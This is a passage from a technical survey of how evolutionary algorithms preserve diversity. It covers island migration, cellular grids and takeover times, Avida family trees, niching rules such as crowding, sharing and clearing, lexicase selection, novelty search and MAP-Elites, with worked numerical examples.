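The theorem describes how running time grows, and its numbers are not a guide for practice. The migration interval is n^(5/3) generations, and the number of blocks can be at most n^(1/6)/16. Even one block therefore needs a string of about 16.8 million bits, which makes the interval more than a trillion generations. Shorter strings might show the same behaviour, but the proof does not cover them.

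### A problem where isolation is enough

Lässig and Sudholt's second example, finding an Eulerian cycle, is less artificial. An Eulerian cycle is a round trip through a network that uses every connection, or edge, exactly once. Specialised algorithms find one quickly, so Lässig and Sudholt use the problem only to test evolutionary search.

The example network has m edges and is shaped like a figure eight, with two equal loops that meet at one crossing. A candidate solution is an ordering of the edges, and its score is how many edges from the start of the ordering form an unbroken walk. Each island holds one ordering, moves a random edge to another position, and keeps the result if it scores no worse.

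The walk usually starts inside one loop and grows until it reaches the crossing. With probability 2/3 it ends up able to continue into the other loop, and the search finishes in an expected time of order m³. With probability 1/3 it closes the first loop instead, and then cannot grow until its start and end have moved around the loop to the crossing.

Mutation can move that point one step at a time without changing the score, but it is equally likely to move it toward the crossing or away from it. Each step takes on the order of m² generations, and this random walk takes on the order of m² steps, so the expected time is on the order of m⁴ generations.

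If λ islands stay isolated for at least m³ generations, the chance that all of them make the wrong choice is 3^(−λ). The expected time, ignoring constant factors, becomes

m³ + 3^(−λ) m⁴

With log₃ m islands, the second term also shrinks to m³. For 729 edges, only six islands are needed to reduce the expected number of generations by a factor of about 729, again ignoring constants. The total work across all six islands still falls more than a hundredfold.

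Frequent migration loses nearly all of this speedup. The first island to reach the crossing has the longest walk, so its solution may spread to all the others before they make their own choices. Lässig and Sudholt proved that this happens with at least a fixed probability if the migration interval, multiplied by the number of islands and by the longest route between any two of them, is at most of order m². The expected time is then at least of order m⁴/log λ, so the speedup is at most logarithmic in the number of islands. Neither theorem covers the wide range of intervals between the two cases.

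Completely isolated islands do as well as islands that rarely communicate when one correct choice on one island is enough to solve the problem. They fail on LOLZ, which requires a long series of correct choices. There can therefore be too little migration only when islands must build on one another's successes. Too much migration is harmful in both problems, because islands copy one another before they have made independent choices or before the scores show which choice was right.

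### Experiments with migration rates

Earlier experiments also found that there can be too little or too much migration. *Island models for cluster geometry optimization* (Leitão, Pereira and Machado, 2015) describes how Grosso divided a population into five islands in the 1980s. Isolated islands improved faster than a single population but stopped at worse scores. A low rate of migration didn't help, but with an intermediate rate the islands matched the single population. Tanese later found that performance fell if the interval between migrations was too short or too long.

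Skolicki and De Jong (2005) separated the effect of the migration interval from that of the number of migrants. When migration was frequent, the interval had the stronger effect, and very short intervals reduced performance. Performance also fell as the number of migrants approached the size of an island's population. Long intervals sometimes reduced performance too, but part of that drop may have come from stopping the runs too early.

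Migration can also depend on convergence rather than a fixed interval. Grosso proposed exchanging members only when islands were close to convergence, and Braun waited until they had converged completely, then used migrants to restore diversity. This gives each island time to develop its own solution, but the designer must decide how to detect convergence.

### Which members should migrate?

Sending an island's best members to other islands spreads good solutions quickly, but it also adds selection pressure, as Cantú-Paz showed. Alba and Troya reported that choosing migrants at random can prevent newcomers from taking over the receiving island. In *Diversity Through Multiculturality*, Araujo and Merelo (2011) tried sending members that differ from the receiving island's population. On two test problems, this did better on average than sending either the best member or a random one, and the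 advantage tended to grow with the number of islands.

Leitão and colleagues measured the effect of several such choices on a problem from chemistry, arranging a cluster of atoms to minimize its energy. The number of arrangements in which a search can get stuck grows exponentially with the number of atoms. They studied a particularly hard cluster of 61 atoms, using a population of 100, usually split into ten islands of ten.

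They compared three policies:

- the best member of one island replaces the worst member of another
- a random member replaces a random member
- a random member replaces a random member other than the best, unless an identical member is already there

The first policy lost by far the most diversity, because a few migrants and their descendants took over the islands. The second preserved much more, but duplicates gradually accumulated, and migrants sometimes displaced an island's best member. The third preserved the most diversity.

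Sending two or four migrants instead of one reduced diversity further. With more migrants, islands reached good scores earlier but also seemed to stop improving earlier. Waiting ten generations between migrations instead of five did not preserve more diversity, and it left the islands idle for long periods. That result probably depends on island size, since ten members soon exhaust what they can do with one migrant.

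These measurements give the average diversity within islands. They do not measure how much the islands differed from one another, which F_ST does. Ten islands that all held the same varied population would score highly.

### Which islands should exchange members?

The pattern of links between islands affects how far a solution must travel and how many migrants move at once. With 16 islands and one migrant per link, the common patterns compare as follows.

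| Links | Exchanges needed to reach the farthest island | Migrants per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 15 | 16 |
| Two-way ring | 8 | 32 |
| Four-by-four grid with joined edges (torus) | 4 | 64 |
| Every island to every other | 1 | 240 |

Geneticists have found that islands which exchange members only with their neighbours diverge substantially more than the standard formula predicts for the same number of migrants, as Whitlock and McCauley point out. A ring of islands should therefore preserve more differences than a complete network with the same amount of migration.

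Leitão and colleagues first compared patterns of connection between islands without equalising the number of migrants. The fully connected islands kept the least diversity, but they also exchanged the most migrants, so either the pattern or the amount of migration could have been the cause. They then had each island send its migrant to one randomly chosen neighbour, so that every pattern had the same number of migrants. The ring still kept more diversity within the islands than the torus or the fully connected network.

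In one-way rings, a new best solution passed from island to island in order, and each island gradually came to resemble the one that supplied its migrants. Late in a run, migrants scored almost the same as the average resident and contributed little. Links in both directions reduced this effect.

More diversity is not always worth a slower spread of good solutions. In experiments by Cantú-Paz and Mejía-Olvera, densely linked islands reached the best solution with fewer evaluations. Sekaj (2004) found dense links suited smooth problems, where a search can follow steady improvements, and sparse links suited rugged ones. The theorem on LOLZ shows that even a problem with many traps can need links denser than a ring, because good solutions must spread faster than the islands fall into the traps.

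The chemistry experiments also show that a gain in diversity may do little for the final result. On the cluster of 61 atoms, the designs differed clearly in diversity, but none found the best known arrangement more than once in 30 runs. Leitão and colleagues then tested their preferred design, a two-way ring with random destinations, on all clusters from 41 to 80 atoms. It succeeded in 329 of 1,200 runs, compared with 278 for a single population in an earlier study. The islands had the higher success rate for 22 of the 40 sizes and the single population for 13, but the difference was statistically significant for only four sizes, all in favour of the islands.

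That modest advantage may not come from the islands alone, because the island version also had weaker selection. It used tournaments of two to select parents, while the single population used tournaments of five.

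## What happens when individuals compete only with their neighbours?

In an island model, any member can compete with any other on its island. The diffusion model instead places the whole population on a grid without borders, one member per site, and each member competes and recombines only with its neighbours. A good solution therefore has to spread from site to site. Computer scientists also call this the cellular or fine-grained model. It is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images.

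The grid usually wraps around, with the right edge joined to the left and the top to the bottom, so every site has the same number of neighbours. A designer has fewer choices to make than with islands, because there is no migration interval or number of migrants to set, only the shape of the grid and the size of the neighbourhood.

### One generation on a grid

*The Influence of Grid Shape and Asynchronicity on Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms* (Dorronsoro, Alba and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard procedure. Each site has four neighbours, and the procedure repeats these steps for every site in each generation.

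1. Take the member at the site and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west.
2. Choose two parents from these five, for example by binary tournament.
3. Cross the parents, mutate the child and score it.
4. Write the child to the same site on a second grid if it scores better than the current member. Otherwise, copy the current member there.

After the computer has visited every site, the second grid replaces the first. All sites therefore change at once, and the order of the visits doesn't affect the result.

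The neighbourhoods overlap. Each member belongs to five of them, its own and those of its four neighbours, so its copies can move one step in any of four directions per generation.

### How fast the best member spreads

On a wrapped grid of 20 by 20 sites, the farthest site from any starting point is ten steps up or down and ten steps left or right. The best member therefore needs at least 20 generations to reach every site, even under the strongest possible selection, in which each site always adopts the best member of its neighbourhood. Under the same rule, the best member would take over a well-mixed population in one generation.

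In a well-mixed population, any copy of the best member can produce further copies anywhere, so the number of copies grows exponentially at first. On a grid, the copies form a patch that can grow only along its edge. Giacobini, Alba and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling Selection Intensity for Toroidal Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms*, show that under the strongest selection the patch is a diamond containing 2t² + 2t + 1 copies after t generations, until it wraps around the grid and meets itself. The diamond has 61 copies after five generations and 181 after nine. A well-mixed population of 400 with binary tournaments, a much weaker form of selection, has about 31 copies after five generations but 288 after nine.

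Binary tournaments slow the patch's growth further. If a site has one copy of the best member among its five candidates, a tournament of two picks that copy with probability 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. On a 32 by 32 grid with only selection active, Giacobini and colleagues measured an average takeover time of 44 generations. The minimum for that grid is 32, and Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 13 for a well-mixed population of the same size.

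The timing of updates also affects how fast takeover happens. When the computer updated sites one at a time, row by row, takeover took only 22 generations. This is below the minimum of 32 because a copy that has just arrived at one site can spread to the next within the same generation. When the computer updated sites in random order, takeover took 27 or 28 generations.

As populations grow, takeover time increases with the side length of a grid, but only with the logarithm of population size when the population is well mixed. Going from 400 members to 40,000 raises the minimum takeover time on a square grid from 20 generations to 200, while the well-mixed figure for binary tournaments rises from about 11 to 19. *Computational Life* reports the same difference for self-copying programs, which have no fitness score. The programs were placed on a grid of 240 by 135 sites and could interact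 only if they were at most two sites apart in each direction. Copiers spread slowly enough for several variants to coexist and compete.

Stretching the grid slows takeover even when the population size stays the same. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* reports takeover times for a population of 4,096, averaged over 1,000 runs for each grid shape. A well-mixed population of that size would need about 15 generations.

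| Grid | Steps to the farthest site | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 83 |
| 32 × 128 | 80 | 118 |
| 16 × 256 | 136 | 225 |
| 8 × 512 | 260 | 450 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 514 | 937 |
| 2 × 2,048 | 1,025 | 2,101 |

On a long, narrow grid, the patch of copies soon spans the full width. After that it can grow only at its two ends, which stay the same length as it spreads, so the number of copies rises at a steady rate.

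### Does slower takeover give better answers?

Dorronsoro and colleagues tested a population of 400 on three grid shapes, running each shape 100 times on each of four problems. All shapes solved two of the problems in every run. The third problem was deceptive. It was made of six-bit parts that each score best with no ones or six ones, but most partial improvements lead toward three ones. The fourth was to design an error-correcting code, a set of 24 strings of 12 bits that differ from one another as much as possible.

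| Grid | Deceptive problem solved | Code problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 57% | 85% |
| 10 × 40 | 58% | 88% |
| 4 × 100 | 61% | 94% |

The narrowest grid succeeded most often but was slower. Its successful runs on the deceptive problem took about 300 generations, compared with 214 on the square grid. The gain in quality was small, and the improvement in average final score was statistically significant only for the code problem.

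The order of updates had a larger effect on the deceptive problem. Updating sites one at a time, which speeds up takeover, cut the success rate to between 23% and 36%. On the code problem, it made little difference to the success rate and usually saved time. The comparison did not include a well-mixed population, so these results can help in designing a grid but not in deciding whether to use one.

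Good solutions also spread faster when neighbourhoods are larger. *The Effects of Varying Population Density in a Fine-grained Parallel Genetic Algorithm* (Li and Kirley, 2002) compared four neighbours with eight on a 40 by 40 grid, using a deceptive problem with 40 six-bit parts. With four neighbours, the population stayed more diverse and found the best answer in all 30 runs. With eight, it fell short by the equivalent of nearly one wrong part per run on average. Neighbourhood size made little difference on two other standard problems.

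Local competition delays the loss of diversity but does not prevent it. Capcarrère, Tettamanzi and colleagues (1998), in *Studying Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, tracked this loss in a row of 150 cells. Each cell was on or off and had its own eight-bit rule, which set its next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The cells had to learn to blink in unison, and those that did badly replaced their rules with altered mixtures of their better neighbours' rules.

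The entropy of the rules fell by at least half in all 75 runs. Identical rules also gathered in blocks. By the end, fewer than about 30% of adjacent pairs of cells had different rules, and the row usually contained fewer than ten of the 256 possible rules. Some uniformity was useful here because the cells had to act together.

In some failed runs, however, the variety of rules shrank while the scores stayed low and almost equal, so the scores alone did not reveal the loss. The row eventually settled on rules that could not solve the task, and mutation was usually too rare to bring back rules that could.

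### Turning a grid into islands

Stretching a grid gives coarse control over how fast solutions spread, because 400 members fit into only a few rectangles. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2006) found a smoother method in *From cells to islands*. They kept the grid square and made each site more likely to choose candidates from its own column than from the columns beside it.

A number α between zero and one sets the strength of this preference. When a site draws a candidate for a tournament, it picks its own member with probability 1/5, the northern and southern neighbours with probability (1 + α)/5 each, and the eastern and western neighbours with probability (1 − α)/5 each.

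| α | North and south, each | East and west, each | Own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.86 | 37.2% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% |

At α = 0, this is the ordinary diffusion model. At α = 1, nothing crosses between columns, so a 20 by 20 grid becomes 20 isolated islands, each a ring of 20 members. At values in between, the columns behave like islands with a small, constant flow of migrants, who can move only to the next column. At α = 0.86, a site draws 5.6% of its candidates from outside its own column.

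Increasing α slows takeover, gently at first and then very steeply above about 0.9. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* found that takeover on a 64 by 64 grid with α = 0.75 takes 118 generations, the same as on a 32 by 128 grid. It also tested two equally good members placed some distance apart in the same row. With α = 0, their copies had mixed all over the grid after 1,000 generations. With higher values, each member's copies occupied a separate region, and the border between the regions was stable.

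Simoncini and colleagues then tried the method on a quadratic assignment problem. The task is to assign 30 facilities to 30 locations, given the distance between any two locations and the flow of traffic between any two facilities. The cost multiplies each flow by the distance it has to travel and adds up the results:

Φ = Σᵢ Σⱼ d(p(i), p(j)) · f(i, j)

Here p(i) is the location of facility i, d is a distance and f is a flow. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible assignments, and many of them are local optima, which no small change improves.

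The population was a 20 by 20 grid of 400 assignments. Crossover swapped facilities within one parent to make it more like the other, and mutation swapped two facilities at random. The researchers ran each value of α 500 times, for 1,500 generations per run, and averaged the lowest costs. The ordinary grid, with α = 0, did worst. Results improved as α rose to 0.86, then worsened as the columns approached complete isolation.

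### Why the most diverse setting was not the best

To find out why, Simoncini and colleagues measured diversity in 100 runs for each value of α. They defined the distance between two assignments as the fraction of the 30 positions at which they differ, and averaged this distance over the whole grid, within columns, and within rows.

On the ordinary grid, diversity fell equally fast in both directions and was close to zero after 800 generations. With a high α, each column quickly became uniform, but the columns stayed different from one another. The whole grid kept more diversity as α approached one.

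Most of that diversity was useless because crossover rarely combined different solutions. The crossover used here changes nothing if the two parents are identical. At an α close to one, nearly every site held the same solution as its neighbours above and below, and it hardly ever took a parent from the side. At α = 0.86, the columns still converged on different solutions, but adjacent columns exchanged members often enough to combine them. On the ordinary grid, different solutions were adjacent only along the edges of large uniform patches, and these edges disappeared as one patch took over.

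Simoncini, Verel and colleagues (2011), in *Centric Selection*, put this trade-off into a formula. It gives the chance that a population finds a new best solution within a given time:

P = 1 − (1 − P₀₀)^n₀₀ · (1 − P₀₁)^n₀₁ · (1 − P₁₁)^n₁₁

The subscript 11 stands for matings between two copies of the current best member, 01 for matings between a copy and some other member, and 00 for matings between two other members. Each n is the number of matings of that type in that time, and each P is the chance that one of them produces a new best member.

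Suppose only mixed matings can produce an improvement, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the best member takes over quickly, there might be 80 mixed matings per generation for 20 generations, which gives a 15% chance of improvement. If it spreads more slowly, there might be 50 per generation for 100 generations, which gives 39%. Near isolation might keep the population diverse for 600 generations but allow only five mixed matings in each, which gives 26%. The population that stays diverse longest therefore does not have the best chance of improving.

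The value 0.86 is not a general recommendation. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008) used longer runs in a follow-up, *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, and found that the best value was 0.92 for the same problem, and 0.92 and 0.94 for two larger ones.

In another attempt to slow takeover, the follow-up let the worse of two candidates win some tournaments. This method treats all directions alike and forms no columns. Surprisingly, it worked best when the worse candidate won 80% to 85% of the time. Scores could still improve because a child could not replace a fitter parent.

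| Problem | Best average cost with columns | Takeover time in generations | Best average cost with weak tournaments | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 facilities | 6,156.3 | 65.7 | 6,152.6 | 79.6 |
| 40 facilities | 242,788 | 75.3 | 243,115 | 70.4 |
| 49 facilities | 23,537.2 | 65.7 | 23,550.3 | 70.4 |

The differences in cost are statistically significant but tiny, at most about 0.14%. The better method had the longer takeover time on two problems and the shorter one on the third. On the 30-facility problem, the better method had more diversity for most of the run but less by generation 2,000. Simoncini and colleagues concluded that neither takeover time nor the amount of diversity explains why a particular setting works best. The way solutions move across the grid also matters.

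This agrees with what Folino and colleagues found for evolved programs on grids and islands, that diversity does not guarantee good convergence.

### Self-copying programs on a grid

*Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes a system in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each new copy replaces the oldest program in its immediate neighbourhood. No algorithm picks parents, but programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The experimenter can also give extra running time to programs that perform a chosen task.

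Adami and Brown compared Avida with Tierra, an earlier system by Tom Ray. Tierra has a single queue for removing programs, so a new program can displace one anywhere in the population. The descendants of one successful program can then quickly replace most other genotypes. In Avida, those descendants have to spread across the grid, which gives other lineages time to evolve their own improvements.

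As evidence, Adami and Brown measured how long genotypes survived. In both systems, the number of genotypes fell with age τ roughly as τ^(−D), up to a cut-off. D was at least 1.6 in Tierra and about 1.14 in Avida, so below the cut-off, genotypes ten times as old were at least about 40 times as rare in Tierra but only about 14 times as rare in Avida. They took Avida's larger share of old genotypes to mean that its population was more diverse.

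This evidence is indirect, because the age of genotypes doesn't measure how many exist at once. The two systems also differed in ways other than geometry, including their mutation rates and the number of copies a genotype needed to be recorded. A stronger test would be to run the same system with and without a grid.

Adami and Brown also rewarded programs for learning to add two numbers. Populations of 1,600 learned this over a wider range of mutation rates than populations of 400. Populations of both sizes lived on grids, so the experiment shows a benefit of size, not of local interaction.

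Interacting only with neighbours can also be too restrictive. Cicala and colleagues divided their self-copying programs among 32 separate grids, each with its own mathematical task. Programs interacted mostly with their neighbours, but the system occasionally paired programs from different grids. These pairings let a solution to one task spread to another grid, and they were key to solving the harder tasks.

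### What a grid does to a family tree

Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, ran the comparison that was missing in 1994. They evolved populations of 3,600 Avida programs, either on a wrapped grid or well mixed. They did 30 runs of about 20,000 generations for each arrangement, recorded every parent and child, and compared the shapes of the family trees.

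Programs on the grid had much higher evolutionary distinctiveness, which measures how much of its ancestry a program does not share with other living programs. This fits with slow takeover, since distant parts of a grid can keep separate lineages for a long time. The average number of steps between two living programs on the ancestry tree, which Hernandez and colleagues measured, did not change significantly. Neither did the tree's balance, meaning how evenly its branches divide. Researchers who use only one measure of ancestry can therefore miss an effect.

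Moreno and colleagues found the same rise in distinctiveness in a much simpler model, with 32,768 members on a ring of 1,024 islands and 1% of members migrating each generation. But weaker selection in a population without islands also raised distinctiveness. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a tree's shape alone whether its long, separate branches came from a grid, islands or mild selection.

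The results also depended on what the researchers counted as one unit of the tree. When they treated all programs with identical code as a single unit instead of tracking each program separately, some effects reversed direction, including several of those from spatial structure. Two teams studying the same population could therefore disagree about whether a grid raises or lowers a measure of its diversity if one tracked individuals and the other tracked genotypes.

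## Can the rule for choosing survivors preserve diversity?

Islands and grids slow the loss of diversity by limiting which members can interact. Another approach, called niching, leaves the population well mixed but changes the survival rule so that members that resemble others are at a disadvantage.

Sudholt compares several such rules by whether they let the (μ+1) algorithm find both perfect answers to TwoMax, all zeros and all ones. Plain selection usually fails because copies of the first answer found take over the population.

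### Why banning duplicates is not enough

An obvious remedy is to reject any child that is identical to a current member. Once the algorithm has found all zeros, copies of that string can no longer fill the population, but near-copies still can. With 100 bits, 100 strings differ from all zeros in just one bit. Each scores 99, at least as much as any member still on its way to all ones. Sudholt's survey gives a theorem that these near-copies almost certainly take over if the population is small compared with the square root of the string length.

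Suppose ten members remain: the all-zeros string and nine of its neighbours. No two are identical, so D is 0.9, the highest possible value for ten members. But their mean distance is only 1.8 positions, compared with about 50 for random strings, and all ten are on the same hill.

A stricter rule allows no two members to have the same score, so a child replaces a current member whose score it matches. The rule fails even in much larger populations, and the expected time to find both answers grows exponentially with the length of the string.

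Suppose the population has found the all-zeros string, while the best member on the other hill has 89 ones. Strings from both hills now compete for the single place with a score of 90. A member with 91 zeros can produce a string for that place by flipping any of those 91 bits, while the member with 89 ones has to flip one of its 11 zeros. The first is about eight times as likely, so strings from the hill whose top the population reached first tend to fill the lower-scoring places too.

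The first ban keeps all genotypes different and the second keeps all scores different, but neither kind of variety ensures that members are on different hills. A population can therefore have maximum entropy in genotypes or scores and still have every member on the same hill, when it needs members on both hills to find both answers.

### Crowding, sharing and clearing

In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with its own parent and replaces it if it scores at least as well. Without crossover, a population of μ members therefore consists of μ lineages that never displace one another. Each lineage is equally likely to end on either of the two answers, so the chance of finding both is at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), or 50% for two members.

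These are the same odds as for isolated islands, because each lineage is in effect an island with one member. Like isolated islands, crowding without crossover would fail on LOLZ, where a search has to build on one lineage's success after another lineage has gone wrong.

Fitness sharing divides a member's score by the number of members near it, with closer members counting for more:

shared score of x = f(x) / Σ sh(x, y)

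sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ)

The sum covers the whole population, including x itself. The distance d(x, y) is the difference in the number of ones, and σ is the distance at which sharing stops, here half the length of the string. The general formula raises d/σ to a power, which is one here. A member with no neighbours within σ keeps its full score, and two identical members with no other neighbours each keep half of their score.

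The table shows two examples with 30-bit strings, so σ is 15. In each, a population of two has just produced a copy of its fitter member, and one of the three strings must be removed.

| Example | String | Score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No ones (two copies) | 30 | 15.0 each |
| A | 20 ones | 20 | 20.0 |
| B | 10 ones (two copies) | 20 | 7.7 each |
| B | 16 ones | 16 | 7.3 |

In example A, sharing protects the weaker string, and the algorithm removes one of the copies. In example B, the strings on the two hills are close enough to lower each other's scores, and the algorithm removes the only one that was climbing toward all ones. A population of two may also start with both members on the same hill. Overall, with sharing, a population of two ends with both members on the same answer more than half the time, which is worse than crowding with two members.

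With three or more members, sharing finds both answers in an expected time of order μn log n, even if all members start on the same hill. Once two members have reached all zeros, the third gets a higher shared score the farther it is from them. For a 30-bit string, the shared score is 10.7 with five ones, 12 with ten and 15 with fifteen, even though the raw score falls from 25 with five ones to 15 with fifteen. The third member therefore moves down the hill, crosses the valley and climbs the other side.

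Sharing can fail again if the algorithm creates several children before it removes any strings. Suppose two copies of the perfect answer, all zeros, produce four more copies and two strings with a single 1. The six copies have shared scores of 3.814 each, and the two slightly worse strings have 3.816. If the population has room for two, the algorithm keeps the worse strings and loses the perfect answer. Sudholt reports that even a population of two with two children per generation almost always ends up with both members on one answer.

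One fix is to choose the group of survivors with the highest total shared score, instead of judging members one by one. This works on TwoMax with as few as two members and one child at a time. Larger batches soon require too much computation, since there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 survivors from 20 parents and 20 children.

Clearing gives the whole reward to the best member of each neighbourhood. The algorithm goes through the members from best to worst, lets each winner keep its score, and sets the scores of all others within distance σ to zero. Because the cleared members all have the same score, selection no longer favours the better ones among them, and they drift. Eventually one drifts far enough from the winner to start its own neighbourhood, and its descendants climb another fitness peak. A variant allows several winners per neighbourhood.

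The proof for σ = n/2 and one winner per neighbourhood requires a population of at least n²/4, which is 225 for 30 bits and 2,500 for 100 bits, though smaller populations may also work. Clearing also works when d is the Hamming distance and on versions of TwoMax whose hills have different slopes, two cases that the proofs for sharing don't cover.

The choice of distance is crucial. If clearing uses the Hamming distance with σ = 1, each neighbourhood contains only one possible string, so the rule does little more than ban duplicates, which is not enough. A designer can set σ correctly on TwoMax because the positions of the two peaks are known in advance, but on most real problems the positions of the peaks are unknown.

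### Selecting on one test at a time

A total score can hide differences that a designer wants to keep, such as which tests a program passes. Lexicase selection uses test scores one at a time instead of adding them up. As Hernandez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm puts the tests in a new random order for each parent it selects. It keeps only the members that do best on the first test, then only the best of those on the second, and so on until one member is left. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random.

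| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 2/3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 1/3 |

In this example, a tournament on total scores would favour B and drive out C, the only program that does very well on the third test. Lexicase selection keeps A and C because each is the best on at least one test. But it never picks B, which is second best on every test, so it can preserve specialists but lose a good all-rounder.

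Another method, Eco-EA, attaches a limited resource to each subtask. A member gains extra fitness for a subtask only while the resource lasts, so a subtask that many members already perform adds less fitness.

### Ancestry as a predictor of success

Hernandez and colleagues compared ancestry and phenotype as predictors of later success under lexicase selection, Eco-EA and fitness sharing, with tournament and random selection as controls. A simple correlation cannot show which predicts better, because diversity can help a population find a good solution, and the solution then reduces diversity as it spreads.

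They therefore used transfer entropy, which measures how much an earlier value of one quantity helps predict another, beyond what the second quantity's own past can predict. Because this tests only prediction, it does not prove that diversity causes success.

In the artificial problem that rewards exploration, each member of the population is a list of 50 numbers. Its score is the highest number plus the numbers after it for as long as they keep decreasing. Each selection method had 50 runs, in each of which a population of 500 evolved for 500,000 generations.

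| Selection method | Result on the exploration problem |
|---|---|
| Tournament | Kept very little diversity of either kind |
| Random | Diversity of ancestry and of phenotype each helped somewhat to predict the other |
| Fitness sharing | Ancestry predicted later scores substantially better than the number of phenotypes |
| Lexicase | Same as fitness sharing |
| Eco-EA | Same as fitness sharing, although diversity of ancestry fell as a run neared a good solution |

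Ancestry still carried information about scores tens of thousands of generations later. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this is because lineages that separated long ago are probably far apart in the space of solutions, so a lost one would be hard to evolve again. Many different phenotypes, however, can be only a mutation or two apart, and these are easy to replace.

The other four problems were counting the odd numbers in a list, performing nine logic operations, sorting 30 values with a fixed sequence of comparisons, and solving a bit-string problem in which each bit's contribution depends on its neighbours. These runs lasted only 1,000 generations. Both predictors were weaker in these runs, but where they clearly differed, ancestry was the better predictor.

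Correlations between diversity of ancestry and score were unreliable within a single selection method. In a pilot experiment with lexicase selection, runs with more diverse ancestry scored clearly higher, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated all the runs with new random seeds. The evidence therefore supports using ancestry more as a warning sign during a run than as a way to rank finished runs.

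### When a stricter rule removes diversity

The details of a survival rule matter a great deal in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. *Similarity-based Analysis of Population Dynamics in Genetic Programming Performing Symbolic Regression* (2018) measured the structure of the formulas and the similarity of their outputs under three algorithms. With standard genetic programming, diversity fell early and then stayed almost constant. The outputs varied more than the structures did, which suggests that small changes to a formula often greatly changed its predictions.

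The second algorithm used strict offspring selection, which accepts a child only if it outperforms its parents. This caused a much larger loss of diversity, especially in the outputs. Successful children enter a common pool, so a parent that produces many of them can spread. Deterministic crowding also compares children with their parents, but each child can replace only its own parent, so no lineage can expand.

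The third algorithm grouped formulas by age, so that new ones did not have to compete with old ones, and regularly refilled the youngest group with random formulas. Diversity rose and fell with each refill. The effect was easy to see in the younger groups and faded in the older ones.

Formulas that fit the data well must make similar predictions on those data, so some loss of diversity in outputs is a sign of progress. *Dynamic observation of genotypic and phenotypic diversity* (2017) concluded that more diversity does not necessarily produce better solutions. A user may still want several different formulas to choose from, and *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies a method designed to keep them.

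### Rewarding novelty

All the rules so far reward high scores, with some adjustment for similarity, but novelty search ignores the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that on deceptive problems the score can lead a search away from the goal. For example, a robot in a maze that earns points for being close to the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it.

The designer first defines a distance between behaviours, such as the distance between the places where two robots stop. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

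1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Calculate its novelty, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Choose parents with high novelty and alter them to make new candidates.

If k is three and a robot stops 1, 2 and 6 metres from the three nearest recorded places, its novelty is 3, the average of those distances. Stopping at a dead end scores high the first time a robot does it, but the score falls as the archive fills with robots that stopped there. The archive also makes the population less likely to cycle between the same few behaviours.

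In experiments by Lehman and Stanley, novelty search did significantly better than a search guided by the objective at solving mazes and making a two-legged robot walk. It works less well when the number of possible behaviours is very large, because the search can keep finding new but useless behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley then reintroduced performance in a limited form with novelty search with local competition, which rewards a candidate for being far from its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour and for outperforming them. A slow kind of robot can therefore survive if it is faster than similar robots. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method was first used to evolve virtual creatures, with walking speed as the measure of performance, and that it produced thousands of kinds, which differed in traits such as height and number of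 joints.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each behavioural kind. The standard example is MAP-Elites, described in Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions of behaviour or design, then divides each dimension into intervals. This creates a grid of cells, each of which can hold one solution.

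The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions. It then picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of its occupant, and measures the new solution's performance and its position on the chosen dimensions. The new solution enters the cell for that position if the cell is empty or the current occupant performs worse. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it.

For example, a designer might want fast robots of different heights and weights. Suppose the grid has four cells and currently holds three robots, with these speeds in metres per second:

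| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | Empty |
| Tall | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The next table follows three new robots and includes the three standard measures that *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists. Coverage is the fraction of cells occupied, the QD-score is the sum of all occupants' scores, and maximum fitness is the best single score.

| New robot | Result | Coverage | QD-score | Maximum fitness |
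|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any arrive | | 75% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Short, heavy, speed 1.0 | Fills the empty cell | 100% | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Tall, light, speed 4.5 | Discarded, since the occupant's speed is 5.0 | 100% | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Tall, heavy, speed 2.5 | Replaces the robot with speed 2.0 | 100% | 11.5 | 5.0 |

In the example, the algorithm discards the second-fastest robot and keeps the slowest, while an ordinary algorithm would do the opposite. Exact copies of the best robot cannot take over the population, because they belong in the same cell as the original. The best robot is also no more likely than any other to become a parent, since the algorithm picks among the occupied cells at random.

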